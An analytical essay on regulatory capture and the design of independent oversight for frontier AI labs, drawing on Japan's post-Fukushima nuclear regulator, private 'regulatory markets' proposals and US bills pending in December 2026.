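Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the trade ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Some retired ministry officials took jobs with the electricity companies. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, a parliamentary commission blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant.

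In September 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for fixed terms, with parliament's consent. A "no-return" rule restricts staff from transferring back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Public money paid for both the old agency and the new one, so the main changes were in how commissioners are appointed and where staff can move. The authority also began to stream its meetings online.

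Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority proved willing to rule against the industry. Operators had to meet tougher earthquake and tsunami standards before restarting their reactors, and by the end of 2025 they had restarted only 14 of the 54 that existed before the Fukushima accident. Lawsuits, local opposition and the retirement of old reactors also kept the number low. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant after serious security failures, and it lifted the order more than two years later. In 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

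Stricter regulation did not make every company candid. While the authority was reviewing the reactor it later rejected, the owner, Japan Atomic Power, rewrote descriptions of rock samples from the site. The authority noticed and suspended the review. As in Gujarat, the clear improvement was in the overseer's ability and willingness to catch problems.

Public trust returned slowly, if at all. In 2015 and 2016, district courts blocked the operation of two reactors that the authority had approved, and the first court found the authority's standards too lax. Other judges later lifted both orders. The *Asahi* newspaper's polls did not show majority support for restarting reactors until 2023, after a sharp rise in energy prices. People may have wanted cheaper electricity without trusting the regulator more.

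The new regulator's separation from the trade ministry also weakened. In 2014 the government appointed a commissioner who had been a director of a nuclear industry association until 2012, although earlier guidelines called for a three-year gap. By 2022, officials who had started their careers in the trade ministry held the top three posts on the authority's staff. That year a campaign group revealed that staff had met trade ministry officials privately to discuss letting reactors run longer. The commissioners approved the necessary rule change in 2023 by four votes to one. The private meetings gave the public a reason to doubt the change, even if it was sound.

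### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that repeated dealings and official discretion help regulators and companies learn to cooperate, but also make capture easier. Their remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations with the company, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. Other groups can compete for its place, so a company that wins over one group may soon face another.

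American law lets a workers' representative accompany government workplace safety inspectors. David Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, found that unionised factories were more likely to be inspected, received closer scrutiny and paid higher penalties than comparable factories without a union. Unionised factories may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that an informed third party makes it harder for inspectors to be lenient. The result does not show that employers came to respect the inspectors more.

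A public-interest group could check whether a regulator had excused a favoured AI lab from a test. The group would need access to details of unreleased models, including some that could help attackers, so the government would probably admit only a few people under strict confidentiality. The public would have to trust those people instead of the regulator. Choosing the group would also be contentious. A lab might believe that an AI safety organisation had itself captured the regulator, while a civil liberties group might have little to contribute on biological weapons. Elected representatives of a lab's technical staff would understand the evidence and already have access to much of it, but they would have a stake in the company's success.

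### Regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a larger role for private overseers. Their system would regulate Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical means to control AI, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. Under their plan, governments would set the required results and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one, but could switch to another. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and any that failed to achieve the results could lose its licence.

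The main AI example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed "red-teaming" company to attack its models and find their weaknesses. An expert panel would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that the best available attacks could not make a model help terrorists produce certain toxins. It would keep reassessing the companies as the technology changed.

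Under Hadfield and Clark's plan for private regulators, the company being checked chooses and pays the checker, the same feature that corrupted audits in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger that these regulators will help their clients cheat, and say that the government must monitor results and make the threat of losing a licence realistic. The game models of Bova and colleagues depend on a similar condition.

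Monitoring results is easier for some risks than for others. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars and see which regulator's clients have too many. Withdrawing a licence after a biological attack would be too late, so the government would have to rely on the panel's judgement of how good the tests were. A private regulator with lax tests could have the same clean record for years as one with excellent tests.

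The market may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, but only a few companies make the most capable models. They acknowledge that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a given type of AI. If four regulators shared five clients, losing one client could ruin a regulator, so each would have a strong reason to be lenient. The government could reduce that pressure by assigning clients to licensed regulators, as in Gujarat, though regulators would then have less reason to cut their costs.

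Two of Hadfield and Clark's examples show what happens when governments neglect private overseers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky investments while they were protected from liability for errors and had no formal government oversight. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise that work properly.

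### Reasons and second looks

An independent overseer can still seem arbitrary if nobody understands its decisions. Abiri recommends making rules in institutions that people already recognise and explaining the rules in familiar forms, including plain-language rulebooks and a record of every change with the reasons for it. Abiri also recommends that people who object to a decision be able to have it reviewed. Impartial reviewers would have guaranteed access to the evidence, work to a published timetable and be able to correct the decision.

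An AI overseer could likewise publish its reasons for clearing a model, let the lab challenge an adverse finding, and let outsiders challenge a favourable one. Letting outsiders appeal matters for perceived capture because, if only companies can appeal, appeals never correct decisions that are too lenient.

In a survey study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, cited by Abiri, respondents thought policies more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even when the policy was internet censorship and the law guaranteed no rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The study suggests that explanations and procedures can build legitimacy even for an authority that does not deserve it. Reviewing a decision a second time can also correct mistakes, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion.

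A review panel can only work if its reviewers are independent. Meta created a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, Abiri says that boards like this have made platforms more transparent, but that relying on the company can limit their independence, their access to data and the effect of their rulings. An AI review panel that needed a lab's permission to see test results would have the same weakness.

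### The bills before Congress

The three bills pending in December 2026 differ most in who would do the testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company released them or used them internally. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on "independent verification organisations". The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, but the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

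The FRONTIER Act is the closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan because it relies on private verifiers. The original version, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), had sponsors from both parties and set heavier duties for larger companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that only about five companies would have had to retain a licensed verifier. With so few potential clients, each one's business could matter a great deal to a verifier.

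The July version addressed the White House accord's lack of an outside standard for audits. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, explains that the verifier would judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough, while a separate auditor would certify that the company had followed it. The newsletter also favors the bill's use of competing industry specialists.

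The verifiers' independence depended on rules that nobody had yet written. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, notes that a new under secretary of commerce would have to set the requirements on conflicts of interest and funding, and criticizes the bill for creating this office in a single line of its definitions. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would also license the verifiers and receive incident reports. This would do little to reassure anyone who fears political control, because one official chosen by a member of the president's cabinet would hold powers that the American audit board and Japan's nuclear authority each divide among five people.

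An earlier draft from June would have shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Without a shield, small non-profits might refuse the work, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But if clients can replace a verifier and nobody can sue it, the verifier has little to fear from being lenient, much like the credit rating agencies before 2008. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the same draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029, plus money from fees. Congress must still approve authorised money each year, so fees would better protect the regulator from political pressure, provided no single lab paid a large share of them.

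Under the SAFE AI Act, testers would not depend on labs for fees or access to models. The outline promises due process, which could include the kind of second review that Abiri recommends. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. This limits the damage from federal capture because states could still enforce stronger rules. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, giving courts a role that does not depend on the regulator's willingness to act. Hashim and colleagues warn that most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the government could halt dangerous models almost immediately.

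Evaluators who work inside a lab every day may come to share its staff's outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each may stay at one site. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could rotate between labs in the same way, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose mission includes promoting American business. Japan moved nuclear safety regulation out of its trade ministry because of a similar conflict of interest. The Commerce Department already houses the government's AI testers, so putting the regulator there would save time, and a new agency would need to recruit many of the same people. But anyone who suspects that the government puts the AI industry's success ahead of safety could reasonably doubt a regulator based there.

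### Scarce experts and access to models

All of these arrangements need people who can test the most capable models, and many such people have worked for the labs. Hadfield and Clark note that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the American government's institute, both worked at OpenAI. Japan had the same difficulty in 2012, when its new nuclear authority took most of its staff from the agency it replaced. International reviewers praised the authority's independence in 2016 but urged it to attract more experienced people.

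Excluding everyone with industry experience would probably leave too few testers. It might also achieve little if AI testers are like Australian nursing home inspectors, whose careers explained little of the difference in how they behaved. Narrower rules could deal with the clearest conflicts by requiring testers to sell any shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before joining a lab they had tested. The waiting period would make it harder for labs to obtain secrets by hiring testers, as KPMG did by hiring the audit board's staff. It would also make the job less attractive, so the government might have to pay more.

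When companies grant access voluntarily, as they do to METR, an evaluator can lose it by acting independently. The American audit board has more power, because a firm that refuses inspection can lose the right to audit listed companies. Even so, China kept the board's inspectors out for years and let them in only in 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits for which they published results.

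A similar threat could work for AI if a government refused to let a company sell a model that evaluators had not been able to examine. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would provide this leverage. It would help less with models a lab uses only internally, unless approval covered those too.

### When honest reports look worse

More honest oversight can make an industry look less safe. In a trial in Gujarat, auditors reported 83% of readings as within the limit at plants that chose their own auditor, but only 68% at plants with an assigned one. Yet the plants with assigned auditors were polluting less by the end of the trial. Someone who saw only the audit reports could have concluded that the reform had failed. Likewise, if AI companies began to report incidents honestly, the number of reported incidents would rise even if their models were becoming safer.

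People who already suspect capture might take the rise as proof that the old overseer hid problems, and they might be right. Abiri warns that disclosure can reduce trust when it reveals failures without showing how anyone will fix them. Keeping the failures secret would avoid that loss of trust at first, but a later leak would reveal both the failures and the secrecy.

An overseer could reduce the problem by publishing a measure of how honest the reports are alongside the number of failures. In Gujarat, the gap between auditors' readings and independent rechecks was nearly 70% smaller at plants with assigned auditors, even though those auditors reported more violations. An AI regulator could publish how often a second team's results contradicted a lab's own report. If labs became more candid, that figure should fall even while reported failures rose.
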